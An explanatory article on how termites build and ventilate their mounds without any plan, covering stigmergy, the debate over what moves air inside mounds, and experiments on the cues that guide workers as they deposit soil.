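# Termite Mound Construction as Competence without Comprehension

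## What do termites build, and why does it look planned?

Termite mounds are structures of soil, saliva and dung that some species of termite build over their nests. The largest stand several metres high, enclose a maze of tunnels and chambers, and house colonies of a million insects or more. They look designed because their parts fit together and keep the colony warm, damp, ventilated and hard for predators to reach. Yet as far as anyone can tell, no termite has any conception of the mound or aims at any of these effects. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the mound a leading example of "competence without comprehension", his phrase for doing something well without understanding what one is doing or why. The example matters outside zoology because people tend to infer a plan from a well-made result, and may now be tempted to do the same with AI systems assembled from many models or programs.

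### The colony and its mound

Termites are social cockroaches. *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel* (Oberst, Lai and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 3,100 species. Many live inside wood or underground and build nothing above the surface. Termites of the genus *Macrotermes* build the best-studied mounds. They belong to the fungus-growing termites, a subfamily that ranges from central Africa to southern Asia.

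Henry Smeathman's *Some Account of the Termites, Which are Found in Africa* (1781) is an early and still useful description of these insects. It is a letter to the president of the Royal Society from a naturalist who had dug into mounds on the West African coast. A colony has one king and one queen, the parents of all or most of the rest. Nearly all their offspring are workers, which are blind and about six millimetres long, and which forage, nurse and build. Soldiers are larger and much rarer (one to every hundred workers, Smeathman thought), and their jaws can only pierce. At the start of the rains, winged males and females leave to found new colonies, and almost all of them die within a day. The queen's abdomen swells with eggs until she has twenty or thirty thousand times the bulk of a worker, and Smeathman counted sixty eggs a minute.

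Workers change jobs as they age. *L'organisation sociale chez des termites champignonnistes du genre Macrotermes* (Leuthold, 1990) reports that in two *Macrotermes* species, workers under about thirty days old tend the brood and the fungus, while older ones forage and do the masonry. The fungus grows on combs that the young workers build from plant matter that foragers bring in. It breaks down the tough parts of the plants, and the termites eat both the fungus and the old comb. Smeathman did not quite know what the combs were. He called them nurseries because they were full of eggs and young, and noted that they were always lightly covered with mould, with white globules the size of a pin's head that looked like tiny mushrooms under the microscope.

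*Termite mound architecture and climate control* (Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the mound, which is the structure above ground, from the nest, where the queen, the brood and any fungus live. People often use the two words interchangeably. The outer wall of a *Macrotermes* mound is a hard shell of soil with fine pores. Behind it are air ducts several times wider than a termite. No termites live in the ducts, and air moves in and out of the nest through them. Some of them are probably the large passages, one of them 33 centimetres across, that Smeathman found winding up inside the shell and took for roads. The fungus gardens are further in, each comb in its own clay chamber, with the brood chambers among them. The royal chamber, a vaulted cell shaped like half an egg, is near the middle, at about ground level in the mounds Smeathman opened. Its doorways admit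 workers and soldiers but are far too small for the king or queen, who never leave.

Mound structure varies between species, and even within one. *Macrotermes gilvus*, in Thailand, builds a simpler mound with no obvious ventilation passages. Oberst and colleagues describe *Macrotermes bellicosus* mounds as smooth and thick-walled in forest but ridged and thin-walled in open savannah.

In a footnote, Smeathman compared a worker termite a quarter of an inch long to a man six feet tall. At that scale, a ten-foot mound corresponds to a building of 2,880 feet, or nearly 900 metres, which he reckoned was almost five times the height of the Great Pyramid. Some mounds are taller still, and *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* (2021) cites reports of mounds over eight metres. Building on this scale takes many termites and can take a long time.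 Karibi-Botoye and colleagues cite an estimate of two million termites in a single colony, weighing 20 kilograms in total, or about a hundredth of a gram each. Researchers have dated some mounds at a hundred years and a few at seven hundred, so generations of workers must have added to mounds that earlier termites began.

### The search for an architect

Smeathman was impressed that the termites' work seemed to meet the colony's needs. This suggests a plan in a way that size alone does not, since a coral reef is bigger. The fit between work and need was clearest in repair. When he broke open a mound with a pickaxe, soldiers rushed out and bit whatever they ran into. Within half an hour they withdrew, and workers came from all directions, each carrying wet soil in its jaws. The work looked confused, but it closed the gap with a regular wall. If he cut away half the mound, the termites sealed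 thousands of exposed galleries with thin sheets of clay by the next morning. If he reduced the whole mound to rubble but left the king and queen, the colony rebuilt it to nearly its old size in about a year. As the queen grew, workers took down the chambers around her and rebuilt them larger and farther away. Smeathman credited the termites with sagacity and foresight, and wrote of them as subjects of a well-run monarchy.

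He even came close to finding an overseer. During repairs, one soldier would stand beside the new wall and beat on it with its jaws every minute or two. The workers answered with a hiss and doubled their pace. But the signal could only make workers hurry; it carried no information about where the next load should go, or whether the gap needed a flat wall or an arch. The queen is no better placed to supervise, because she is immobile in a sealed cell that may be more than a metre from the work. The details of the structure serve the colony, yet nobody has found a supervisor who directs the building or anything like a drawing for the workers to follow.

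In *The Soul of the White Ant* (1925), the South African writer and naturalist Eugène Marais put the question more sharply than Smeathman had: "who is the architect who designs the plans which the workers execute". He thought that calling the behaviour instinct explained nothing. He also doubted that the architect could be the worker, which sets down one grain and goes back for another, and which would need the intelligence of a god to foresee the tower. Marais therefore placed the plan outside the individual. He regarded the colony and its mound as a single composite animal, with workers and soldiers acting as its blood cells and the queen as its brain. He believed the queen exerted an influence that human senses could not detect, and that it passed through earth and metal, weakened with distance and ended with her death. He called the result a group soul.

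The chief evidence was an experiment in which a steel plate is driven through a breached mound, cutting off contact between the termites on either side. Marais says that the two groups still build matching halves of an arch or tower, and that if the queen is killed, work stops on both sides at once. He gives no measurements of the halves, so it is hard to know how well they matched. Even a perfect match would show only that the two groups were not copying each other. They could have matched without a shared plan, because similar workers that meet similar edges, soil and air would build similar walls. The queen's death doesn't settle much either, since the workers could need her to keep working without getting a plan from her, much as a building site needs electricity. Marais was a good observer, and he also recorded that termites persist in mistakes and build useless turrets that endanger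 the colony, which is hard to reconcile with a master plan.

Theraulaz and Bonabeau, in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999), describe two camps in the early study of insect societies. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, like Marais, looked for the answer at the level of the whole colony. He argued in 1911 that an ant colony is an organism in its own right, but he offered no mechanism and later had to call its organisation an "at present inexplicable emergent level". The French biologist Etienne Rabaud held that each insect behaves exactly as it would alone, so that collective work is merely many individual works side by side. His mechanism was that insects with the same reflexes respond to the same stimuli, but this made coordination look like an accident.

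Pierre-Paul Grassé, a French zoologist, proposed an explanation between the two in 1959. He studied how workers of a genus he called *Bellicositermes*, now usually counted as *Macrotermes*, build a new chamber around their queen after the old nest has been broken up. (Smeathman had seen the same thing in a glass bowl, where workers began an arched shell over an exposed queen and finished it overnight.) As Theraulaz and Bonabeau summarise Grassé's observations, the workers at first dropped pellets of soil here and there, without coordination. Once one deposit happened to reach a critical size, and if there were enough builders, workers began adding their pellets to the existing heaps, which grew into pillars and strips of wall. As a feature grew, the place that attracted new soil moved with it, and when it was complete the workers turned to another.

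Grassé named this process stigmergy, from the Greek words for a goad and for work. In the translation given in Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy*, "The worker does not direct his work, but is guided by it." He meant the term to resolve what Theraulaz and Bonabeau call the coordination paradox, in which each insect seems to pay little attention to its neighbours while the colony's work looks organised. On Grassé's account, both appearances are correct because the insects influence one another through the soil. A pellet left by one worker changes what the next worker encounters, whether or not the second ever saw the first.

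That explanation is only an outline until we know which feature of a heap of soil makes a termite add to it. Theraulaz and Bonabeau proposed a pheromone in the pellets, but several later experiments have called that into question. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* (2024) reports that researchers still do not agree on what the stimuli are.

### Stigmergy, template and blueprint

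Stigmergy is coordination in which completed work changes the surroundings, and the changed surroundings prompt further work. Even an insect building alone can work this way. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a solitary Australian mud wasp, *Paralastor*, that digs a hole, lines it with mud and then builds a curved funnel over the entrance in five stages, with the end of each stage prompting the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage was complete. The wasp inspected the damage several times, then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. A round hole in mud is what normally prompts the wasp to start a funnel. When builders work this way, one can leave and another can take over at any point, because the newcomer needs only the state of the work to continue.

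A template is a pattern already present in the surroundings that guides where building happens. Smeathman noticed that the royal chamber is always in proportion to the queen, with a length of about two centimetres in a young colony and twenty or more in an old one. Workers don't have to measure her to achieve this. If they set down soil where her odour has faded to a certain strength, the wall will stand at a certain distance from her body, so the chamber will be longer for a longer queen. Unlike a growing pillar, the odour is not made by the builders, and adding a pellet does not alter it. The two can operate together, with the queen's odour determining roughly where the wall goes and the heaps of soil determining which spots along that line become pillars.

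A blueprint is a representation of the finished structure that the builder consults. A mason who finds a hole in a half-built chimney looks at the drawing, sees no hole there, and bricks it up. Smith's wasp did not respond to a hole this way, which is good evidence that it was not working from a picture of a complete funnel. Only interference could reveal this, because a wasp with a blueprint and a wasp responding to a chain of stimuli would build the same funnel if left undisturbed.

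### What it takes to represent a goal

The blueprint is a case of a represented goal. A system has a represented goal when some part of it encodes the goal and the system uses that part to choose what to do. A thermostat is the standard simple example. Its set point, say 20 degrees, is a physical setting, and the thermostat switches the heating on or off by comparing the room's temperature with that setting. If someone turns the dial to 23 and changes nothing else, the thermostat will warm the room to 23.

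A deep cellar stays at 12 degrees all year because the earth around it evens out seasonal temperature changes. No part of the cellar represents that temperature. Someone with only a temperature record could not distinguish the cellar from a room with a thermostat set to 12 degrees. To tell which one has a goal, one has to look for the part that encodes it, or change something and observe the effect.

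An architect's drawing encodes much more than a dial does, because it describes a whole building that does not yet exist. Like the dial, it sets a goal only while it is in use, as when builders check their walls against it. Neither example requires much understanding from whatever carries out the work. A thermostat works without any understanding of warmth, and a bricklayer can follow a drawing without being told what the building is for.

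Marais, in effect, put the plan for the mound in the queen. Grassé gave the guiding role to the soil, where a half-built pillar prompts a termite to add the next pellet but contains no picture of the finished arch or chamber. Individual termites could still have small goals. A worker may well have an internal threshold, of dampness for instance, that determines whether it drops its load or carries it farther, much like the setting on a thermostat's dial. But that threshold would concern only the air around the termite's head, not the mound.

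## How does a mound ventilate the nest?

A large termite colony would suffocate without ventilation. J. Scott Turner, an American biologist who spent years measuring gases in Namibian mounds, explains in "A Superorganism's Fuzzy Boundaries" (*Natural History*, 2002) that a couple of million termites consume oxygen about as fast as a large rabbit. The fungus they grow, along with bacteria and other microbes in the nest, raises the total to that of a cow.

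Estimates of the amount of air vary widely. The Swiss entomologist Martin Lüscher calculated that a large colony needs at least 240 litres of oxygen a day, the amount in 1,200 litres of fresh air. *Thermoregulation and ventilation of termite mounds* (Korb, 2003) cites measurements from another species, *Macrotermes jeanneli*, of 100,000 to 400,000 litres of air a day, containing 800 to 1,500 litres of carbon dioxide. The figures differ partly because Lüscher's 1,200 litres would be enough only if the colony extracted all the oxygen. *M. jeanneli* builds mounds with an open chimney, and most of the air that leaves them is barely used.

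### Getting gas to the wall and through it

Carbon dioxide has to travel from the nest, which in many species is underground, to the inner face of the mound's outer wall, and then pass through the wall. Oxygen follows the same path in reverse.

Diffusion is the random drift of molecules from where a gas is concentrated to where it is scarce. It doesn't require the air as a whole to move, but the time it takes grows with the square of the distance. *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation* (King, Ocko and Mahadevan, 2015) estimates that gas takes about four days to diffuse two metres. By the same rule, it would cross a centimetre of open air in less than ten seconds. Diffusion is therefore far too slow to carry gas between the nest and the top of a large mound, but fast enough to carry it through a thin wall if the wall has pores.

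King and colleagues studied *Odontotermes obesus*, a fungus-growing termite common in southern Asia, whose mounds have no visible holes. They compared the mound wall to a "breathable windbreaker" because it lets gas diffuse through but resists wind. The wall material is 37–47% air by volume, with pores about five thousandths of a millimetre wide. The researchers cut a hollow cone 20 centimetres tall from a mound, sealed its base and injected cooking gas, which diffused out over about two hours. Pumping air through the cone was much harder, because narrow pores resist a flow driven by pressure. Winds at the site rarely exceeded five metres a second. A wind of that speed presses on the wall with about 15 pascals and pushes air through it at only a hundredth of a millimetre per second.

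So air has to move in bulk between the nest and the wall, and that takes energy. Researchers have proposed three sources: the colony's heat, the wind, and the daily rise and fall in temperature.

### What moves the air?

Lüscher proposed in 1955 that the colony powers its own ventilation. In a large nest, the termites and fungus together give off up to 100 watts of heat. On his account, this heat warms the air, which rises through a central shaft to the top of the mound and spreads into narrow ducts just under the surface. There it cools, loses carbon dioxide and takes up oxygen through the wall, and sinks back to the nest. Engineers call such a loop a thermosiphon. It would regulate itself, since a hotter nest would drive a faster flow, which would cool it. The idea entered the textbooks, although Korb and Linsenmair complained in *Ventilation of termite mounds* (2000) that nobody had tested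 it critically.

Turner looked for Lüscher's loop in the mounds of *Macrotermes michaelseni* and could not find it. The air seemed to move without any pattern. After tracing it for three years, Turner concluded that the wind was responsible. Wind is faster at the top of a tall mound than at ground level, and it pushes air in through the porous soil on the windward side and sucks it out on the sheltered side. Because wind comes in gusts, the air inside would move back and forth, mixing stale air with fresh much as breathing does in a lung.

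Korb and Linsenmair tested Lüscher's theory in Ivory Coast on the mounds of *Macrotermes bellicosus*, which are ridged in the savannah and smooth in the forest. In the savannah, the sun heated the air in the ducts inside the ridges until it was warmer than the nest. This air rose towards the top of the mound, pulling air rich in carbon dioxide out of the nest and exchanging gas through the thin walls on the way. At night the ridges were cooler than the nest and this flow stopped. Warm air then rose from the nest through the central shaft, much as in Lüscher's scheme, but little air flowed back down the ridges. Korb adds that air rose most strongly in the ridges that got the most sun, which gusts of wind can hardly explain.

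These proposals predict different airflows. Lüscher's loop should run up the centre and down the sides at all hours, and should stop when the colony dies. Air driven by wind should speed up, slow down and reverse with the gusts. If daily temperature changes drive the flow, it should reverse between day and night, even in an empty mound. But researchers had mostly inferred the flows from temperatures, carbon dioxide levels or the spread of an injected gas, and different patterns of airflow can produce the same readings.

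### Measuring the air directly

Airflow in a mound was difficult to measure directly. The air moves at a few centimetres per second, too slowly for commercial sensors, and a sensor that gives off much heat creates its own updraught. Termites also attack anything foreign and plaster it with mud, often within ten minutes.

King and colleagues built a probe from three glass-coated temperature sensors in a line, each 0.3 millimetres across. Every ten seconds, a pulse of electric current heated the middle sensor, releasing a tiny puff of warm air. In still air, the puff warms the two outer sensors almost equally, but moving air carries more of the heat to one of them. Comparing their responses gives the direction and speed of the flow. The team took each reading twice, turning the probe upside down for the second to expose any bias.

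The researchers used the probe on 25 live mounds near Bangalore, nearly all of them in shady forest. An *O. obesus* mound has buttresses down its sides, which they call flutes, and each contains a large vertical duct. They drilled into 78 flutes and kept the probe in each for at most five minutes. They never measured the same flute twice, because the termites' repairs go on for hours and change the shape of the duct. They also visited each mound at different times of day, so that they would not mistake the peculiarities of one mound for a daily pattern.

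By day, air in the flutes moved gently upwards. At night it moved downwards and much faster, often beyond the range for which the team had calibrated the probe. The temperatures in the mound fit this pattern. Flutes are thin and exposed, so they warm up and cool down quickly, while the thick centre of the mound changes temperature more slowly. Warm air therefore rises in the flutes by day and, since the passages form a connected circuit behind a nearly windproof wall, cooler air must sink in the central chimney. At night the flow reverses. The team measured only the flutes and inferred what happened in the chimney. That inference has good support, because the air coming down the flutes at night was clearly warmer than the air outside, as it would be if warmer air rising in the chimney were pushing it.

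The researchers also found an intact abandoned mound, where they could leave the probe in place because there were no termites to wreck it. The flutes had the same temperature differences as those of live mounds, and in four of the five they measured, the airflow reversed on the same daily schedule. The fifth went against the trend, as did a few flutes in live mounds, probably because air takes odd routes through irregular passages. When they shaded the mound with a tarpaulin, some midday details disappeared but the daily cycle continued.

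They also tracked carbon dioxide in one live mound, drawing air through tubes every 15 minutes for most of a day and night. During the day the gas built up to nearly 6% in the nest but fell to a fraction of 1% in the chimney 1.5 metres above ground. After the evening reversal, the stronger night flow carried stale air up from the nest, and levels stayed fairly low everywhere until morning. Ocko told Harvard Magazine's *Termites' Cathedral Mounds* (2015) that the team sometimes called this flushing "the sneeze event". These measurements come from a single mound over a single day-night cycle.

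Could such small temperature differences really move the air? King and colleagues checked by treating the mound as a vertical loop of pipe with one side warmer than the other. The warm column of air weighs less, and the difference in weight drives the flow against friction. A taller loop has more driving pressure and more friction in the same proportion, so the height cancels out, leaving

V = ραΔTgr² / 16μ

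where V is the speed of the air, ρ its density, α the fraction by which it expands per degree, ΔT the temperature difference, g the acceleration due to gravity, r the radius of the pipe and μ the viscosity of air. A difference of 3 °C and a radius of 3 centimetres give 35 centimetres per second, about ten times the observed speed. Real passages have bottlenecks that a smooth pipe does not. An estimate that far out cannot confirm the details of the mechanism, but it does show that there is plenty of driving force.

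### How the rivals fared

Lüscher's theory fit the measurements worst. By day, air in *O. obesus* mounds flows in the opposite direction to the one he predicted, and the nest is almost always the coolest part of the mound's central axis, whereas a thermosiphon driven by the nest would need it to be warmer than the air above. The night flow does match his prediction, going up the centre and down the sides. But the abandoned mound had the same cycle with no colony, which rules out colony heat as the main cause. Its night flow was much weaker than that of the live mounds, either because of its shape or because living colonies may add to the flow at night. One empty mound is not enough to tell which.

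Wind also explained little of the airflow at this site. The researchers aimed a powerful fan at a mound, both steadily and in pulses, but this produced no noticeable gusts inside. Natural fluctuations in the flow were at most about a millimetre per second. But the forest in Bangalore was a poor place to test the wind theory, because there was so little wind.

The daily temperature cycle fits the flow measurements, and Korb and Linsenmair had also reported that air near the surface rises by day. But the two studies differ on when the nest gets its fresh air. Carbon dioxide in the savannah mounds of *M. bellicosus* was low by day and higher at night, the reverse of the cycle in *O. obesus*. The most likely explanation is that strong sun on a savannah ridge creates a large temperature difference by day, whereas in the shaded Indian mounds the difference was larger at night. If so, the same mechanism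 ventilates both, and carbon dioxide clears from the nest when the temperature difference is greatest.

### Sunnier mounds and leakier walls

The next test was in Namibia, where the mounds are exposed to strong sun and wind. *Solar-powered ventilation of African termite mounds* (Ocko, King and colleagues, 2017) reports 121 measurements made with the probe in about 30 mounds of *M. michaelseni*. Turner, a co-author, had based the wind theory on this species. The mounds have no flutes and stand in open savannah, where the temperature varied by 15–20 °C over a day.

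The air again circulated between the edge and the centre in a daily cycle, but here the sun's position also mattered because it heated one side of the mound more than another. The flow in a duct correlated with the estimated temperature difference at 0.76 when Ocko and colleagues accounted for the direction the duct faced, and at 0.63 when they did not.

Wind played a smaller part. It visibly affected short-term fluctuations inside the mound only when it blew faster than about three metres a second. In an earlier survey nearby, winds that strong occurred about 8% of the time at a height of 1.5 metres and 15% at 2.5 metres. But the team worked in the dry season, when termites build little and the walls are probably at their least permeable. In the rainy season, *M. michaelseni* opens a network of tunnels near the surface, so wind may matter more then. That would help reconcile the new measurements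 with Turner's.

Unlike in the Indian mounds, carbon dioxide stayed close to 5% day and night in both the nest and the chimney. It measured 4–6% just inside the outer wall of several other mounds. Air inside was evidently mixing well, so the slow stage must have been gas exchange through the wall. In *O. obesus* by day, the slow stage is movement from the nest to the wall. Ventilation requires both stages, and a high reading in the nest isn't enough to determine which one is slow.

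Some mounds exchange air through open shafts instead of through the wall. *Termite mound architecture regulates nest temperature and correlates with species identities* (Vesala, Harjuntausta and colleagues, 2019) describes the mounds of *Macrotermes subhyalinus* in Kenya, which have wide shafts that open at different heights. Wind blowing across the upper openings lowers the pressure there and draws air out, and fresh air enters lower down. The shafts do not run into the nest, so gas has to cross layers of soil to reach them. The distinction between open and closed mounds is not sharp. Oberst and colleagues note that *M. bellicosus* builds closed mounds in West Africa and mounds with openings near the base in Uganda, and the supposedly closed Namibian mounds had scattered holes about five millimetres wide.

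Where there are no large holes, ventilation depends a lot on the fine structure of the wall. Singh, Muljadi and colleagues X-rayed two nests of *Trinervitermes geminatus*, one from Senegal and one from Guinea, and simulated how gas would move through their outer walls (*The architectural design of smart ventilation and drainage systems in termite nests*, 2019). The Senegal wall had tiny pores between soil particles and a network of larger ones, probably gaps between the pellets workers had pressed together. When the team stirred some of the wall into a slurry and let it dry, only the tiny pores came back. In the simulations, carbon dioxide diffused three to eight times faster through the whole wall than through the small pores alone. The larger pores also emptied first after a soaking, which reopened a path for air while the rest of the wall was still wet.

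It is unclear whether the termites do anything in particular to produce these gaps, since a pile of roughly round pellets will have gaps anyway. *T. geminatus* grows no fungus, so its walls may be a poor guide to those of *Macrotermes*. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues list a permeability for *M. michaelseni* walls more than eighty times that of *T. geminatus* walls.

Their 2025 review calls the daily solar cycle the most widely accepted mechanism, with wind as a possible contributor in windy places and seasons. However, the direct airflow measurements supporting it come from two species, and it cannot explain every mound. In the thin, blade-shaped mounds of the Australian *Amitermes meridionalis*, which have a large surface for a small colony, gas moves mainly by diffusion. Guy Theraulaz, one of the review's authors, says in American Scientist's *Climate Control in Termite Mounds* that diffusion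 also ventilates small nests. This is consistent with diffusion times, since gas that needs four days to diffuse two metres needs only about an hour to diffuse 20 centimetres. It is still unknown how medium-sized mounds ventilate the nest without a chimney, how ventilation continues when the air in the mound is nearly saturated and water can block the pores, and what each kind of chamber and passage contributes.

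### Ventilation is not air conditioning

Popular accounts often describe a mound as an air conditioner, which conflates gas exchange with temperature control. Lüscher combined the two because, in his theory, one loop of air did both. The summary of his 1961 *Scientific American* article, "Air-Conditioned Termite Nests", describes the nests as doing both in a single sentence. Without the loop of air, there is no reason to assume that gas exchange and temperature control have the same cause.

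A nest's temperature is steady mainly because a large mass of soil warms and cools slowly. The temperature is about as steady in mounds with no termites. The colony's heat does warm the nest, to about the 30 °C that suits the fungus. *Climate control in termite mounds* (Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the review, reports that inhabited nests of *M. bellicosus* averaged about 29.9 °C and empty ones about 26.8 °C. Airflow has little effect on nest temperature, which Turner reports in Natural History did not change when experimenters capped mounds. In Namibia, Ocko and colleagues found carbon dioxide evenly mixed through a mound that still had warm and cool parts, because soil stores and conducts heat.

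Researchers still disagree about whether the mound or the ground regulates the nest's temperature. The underground nests of *M. michaelseni* closely follow the temperature of the soil a metre down, which suggests that the mound has little effect. In *Trinervitermes trinervoides*, whose nest is inside the mound, the mound clearly insulates the nest. When researchers damaged one mound while installing instruments, the nest temperature became unstable and fell until the termites repaired it.

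Confusion about how mounds ventilate also influenced the Eastgate Centre in Harare, a large building that opened in 1996 with a cooling system based partly on Lüscher's theory. The system works well, but as ASME's *What Termites Can Teach Engineers* explains, it absorbs the day's heat in large storage blocks and uses powerful fans, which termites don't have, to clear that heat at night.

Gas exchange and warmth can conflict. The thick-walled forest mounds of *M. bellicosus* have little surface area, so they hold in carbon dioxide as well as heat. The excess carbon dioxide slows the fungus, which then gives off less heat. The nests average 28 °C, about two degrees below what the fungus needs to thrive. Korb argues that these mounds are a compromise between gas exchange and warmth. When Korb and Linsenmair cut down the trees shading some of the mounds, the termites built more complex surfaces,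 like those of savannah mounds, and the carbon dioxide level fell.

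## What does a termite respond to when it puts down soil?

After Korb and Linsenmair cut down the trees, the termites reshaped whole mounds, but each worker moved only one pellet of soil at a time. Explaining the new shape requires knowing what makes a worker drop its pellet in one spot rather than a centimetre away. Biologists have proposed scents, the feel of the surface, the presence of other workers and the dampness of the air. For decades, the most popular explanation was the cement pheromone, a scent that workers supposedly add to each pellet and that leads others to put more soil there.

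### Making and fixing a pellet

*Odontotermes obesus*, the Indian species in whose mounds King and colleagues measured airflow, makes its pellets by sticking grains of damp soil together with saliva. Zachariah, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Building mud castles*, found that large workers' pellets had 3.7 times the volume of small workers' pellets. A large worker's pellet weighed 17% as much as the worker, and a small worker's pellet weighed 9% as much.

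The workers used glass beads as readily as the local red soil, and they accepted steel balls once the researchers had roughened them. Water content mattered more than the material. If the soil held less than about 15% of its dry weight in water, the workers could not get the grains to stick, and above 60% they could not walk on it. Pellets were about the same size whether the workers were repairing a mound or digging themselves into damp soil in a dish, so a worker can make a pellet without any information about its purpose.

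Howse (1965) described how a worker of *Zootermopsis nevadensis*, a termite that lives inside a single piece of wood, fixes a particle in place. When its antennae touch the cement, it presses the particle in with a side-to-side rocking of the head. Every so often it opens its jaws and holds the particle loosely between its palps, the small feelers beside the mouth. If the particle doesn't move, the worker lets go, turns and walks downwards, guided by an odour trail and gravity. The worker checks only whether the particle has stuck, not whether the wall is in the right place.

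Zachariah and colleagues filmed workers repairing a breach in a mound. The workers placed pellets all around the rim of the hole, with small ones among the large. This mixture packs tightly and makes a strong wall. The researchers suggest that small workers detect the gaps between large pellets and fill them. That is possible, but the pellets would also end up mixed if workers of both sizes dropped their loads in the same area.

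### The scent of the queen

The best evidence that a scent determines where termites build comes from the chamber around the queen. *An analysis of building behaviour of the termite Macrotermes subhyalinus (Rambur)* (Bruinsma, 1979) studied how workers begin this chamber in a perspex box with a queen. *Modelling the Role of Trail Pheromone in the Collective Construction* (Hill and Bullock, 2015) describes the routine. A worker grooms the queen's abdomen, leaves her, picks up a pellet and wanders two to five centimetres away. It fixes the pellet to the ground with faecal cement, then returns to groom her. Heaps grow into pillars much as Grassé described, and the workers' paths to them become shorter and straighter.

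When Bruinsma gave workers a freshly killed queen, they built walls at a roughly constant distance from her body, but they built none around a wax dummy. A dead queen cannot direct the workers, and the dummy had her shape but not her smell, so scent is the most natural explanation. Bruinsma concluded that the queen gives off a building pheromone, which workers spread over her body as they groom her. The scent acts as a template that fits the chamber to her size.

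The queen's scent cannot explain the rest of the mound. It would have to travel a metre or more through soil and air to reach the outer wall, and workers in most later experiments built without a queen present.

Even in the royal chamber, workers also respond to scent trails and touch. They lay the trails as they walk, and Bruinsma found that they put soil along the edges. He took this as evidence against Grassé's view that the first pellets land at random. When he prevented workers from laying trails, they built flattened ridges close to the queen and no pillars. The feel of small metal balls on the ground was also enough to make workers put soil down.

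### The supposed scent in the soil

Bruinsma also believed he had found good evidence for a cement pheromone. According to Hill and Bullock's summary, he held that the faecal cement contains a scent that attracts workers from up to 1 or 1.5 centimetres away and makes them more likely to add a pellet. Such a scent would explain why heaps keep growing once started, and mathematical models that assume it produce pillars.

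But Bruinsma also found that workers responded as strongly to week-old soil as to fresh soil. Bardunias, Calovi and colleagues (2020) point out in *The extension of internal humidity levels beyond the soil surface* that workers expanding a mound have to walk over earlier deposits to reach the building site. If the scent lasts a week, they will meet it all along the route and may drop their loads too soon. Bruinsma tried to save the scent explanation by suggesting that wet soil releases more of the scent than dry soil. Bardunias and colleagues reply that the scent would then only indicate wetness, which termites can already detect by sensing water vapour from the soil with their antennae.

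The smell of freshly deposited soil also prompts termites to dig. If the smell made workers as likely to remove soil as to add it, a heap would not grow.

In 2015 Petersen and colleagues tracked individual workers of *Macrotermes michaelseni* on video and automatically labelled what each was doing. They found that recently handled soil made workers linger. As Giulio Facchini and colleagues point out in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, an ordinary colony odour could have this effect, and the workers might otherwise behave on marked soil as they do on unmarked soil. A worker that spends longer in a place will put down more soil there even if nothing in the soil prompts it to.

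A year earlier, Fouquet and colleagues had compared scent with structure in the South American termite *Procornitermes araujoi* and concluded that structure was the stronger stimulus. Raised lumps were enough to make workers drop their pellets, although a worker can respond to a lump only when it is close enough to touch it. Neither study rules out a cement pheromone, but together their findings explain most of the behavior without one.

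### Where other termites are digging

Termites have to dig up soil before they can build with it, and the digging affects where they build. In *Excavation and aggregation as organizing factors in de novo construction*, Green, Bardunias and colleagues (2017) tracked large workers of two *Macrotermes* species as they began work in experimental arenas. The workers concentrated their digging at a few sites, which then served as templates for putting soil down.

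*Starting a Termite Mound*, in Professional Pest Manager, reports that some workers were readier to dig than others, and that all were more likely to join a site where more termites were already digging. Green and colleagues' statistical analysis linked this tendency to the digging itself, not to any chemical that stimulates building. Their simulations matched the early stages of construction better when digging and crowding organised the work than when deposited soil did.

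This is a self-reinforcing process like the one Grassé described, but it does not depend on marked pellets. It is also not purely stigmergy, because workers respond to each other as well as to the results of their work. It does not explain how a worker with a full load chooses a spot near the pit, or why others don't dig that soil up again.

### A surface with hollows and humps

Calovi, Bardunias and colleagues (2018), in *Surface curvature guides early construction activity in mound-building termites*, note that nobody has yet identified a cement pheromone. They tested whether termites respond to the shape of the ground instead. They 3D-printed a surface with hollows, humps and flat areas, and coated it with about two millimetres of damp nest soil. They then filmed 25 large workers of *M. michaelseni* on it from above for up to an hour.

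In an ordinary arena, a hollow is also a low place with sloping sides, so it is hard to tell whether termites respond to curvature, height or slope. The researchers therefore ran trials with the surface lying flat, tilted at 45 degrees or standing upright. Turning the surface changed the height and slope of every point but not the curvature. Across 28 trials, workers moved the most soil in concave places, whichever way the surface faced. Height and slope had no consistent effect.

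Workers also tended to gather in the hollows before they began to dig. But curvature was linked less strongly to where they walked than to where they moved soil, so their gathering in the hollows does not fully explain why they moved soil there.

The team measured soil movement by comparing images from the first and last five minutes of each film. This method shows that soil has shifted but not whether termites dug it out or put it down. The researchers saw by eye that most deposits were right beside the places where workers had dug. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that curvature affects where termites work, but it cannot separate the cue for building from the cue for digging.

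### The edge of the humid air

Termites dry out easily. Bruinsma found that workers lost 20–40% of their weight over repeated building runs and stopped building if they could not drink. Relative humidity is about 93% in the large passages of a *M. michaelseni* mound and can be much lower outside.

Bardunias and colleagues proposed that humid air from inside the mound extends a short way past the surface where workers are building, like a bubble. A worker can walk freely in this air, but stops where it meets drier air and puts down its pellet of soil. The wet soil makes the air around it more humid, so the edge of the bubble moves outwards and the next worker can go a little farther.

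Researchers measured humidity at active building sites on three Namibian mounds, where fresh soil forms crests with troughs between them. In calm air, humidity was 93% in the troughs, 89% at the rim of a crest and 61% half a centimetre above the rim. An artificial breeze of 0.8 metres per second reduced humidity at the rim to 71% but did not change it in the troughs.

The researchers then scraped fresh soil from building sites and covered the sites with plastic cups for 12 hours. Termites brought an average of 77 grams of soil (dry weight) into intact cups and 41 grams into cups with holes and slits. Moisture may not be the only cause of this difference, because an intact cup also keeps out wind and may hold in heat, carbon dioxide and the smell of the colony.

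To isolate humidity, the team put groups of 35 large workers on a plate in a chamber, where they could fetch damp soil through a five-millimetre hole. The groups moved an average of 6.8 grams of soil in four hours at 80% humidity and 4.9 grams at 40%. Colonies differed greatly, but the effect of humidity remained after the researchers accounted for those differences.

These experiments show that humid air encourages building. They give less support to the idea that a worker drops its pellet at the edge of the bubble, because the team measured how much soil the termites moved and how far it spread, not where each pellet landed in relation to the humidity. The best direct sign that workers do this is that those on the mound regularly waved their antennae in the air beyond the edge of the structure.

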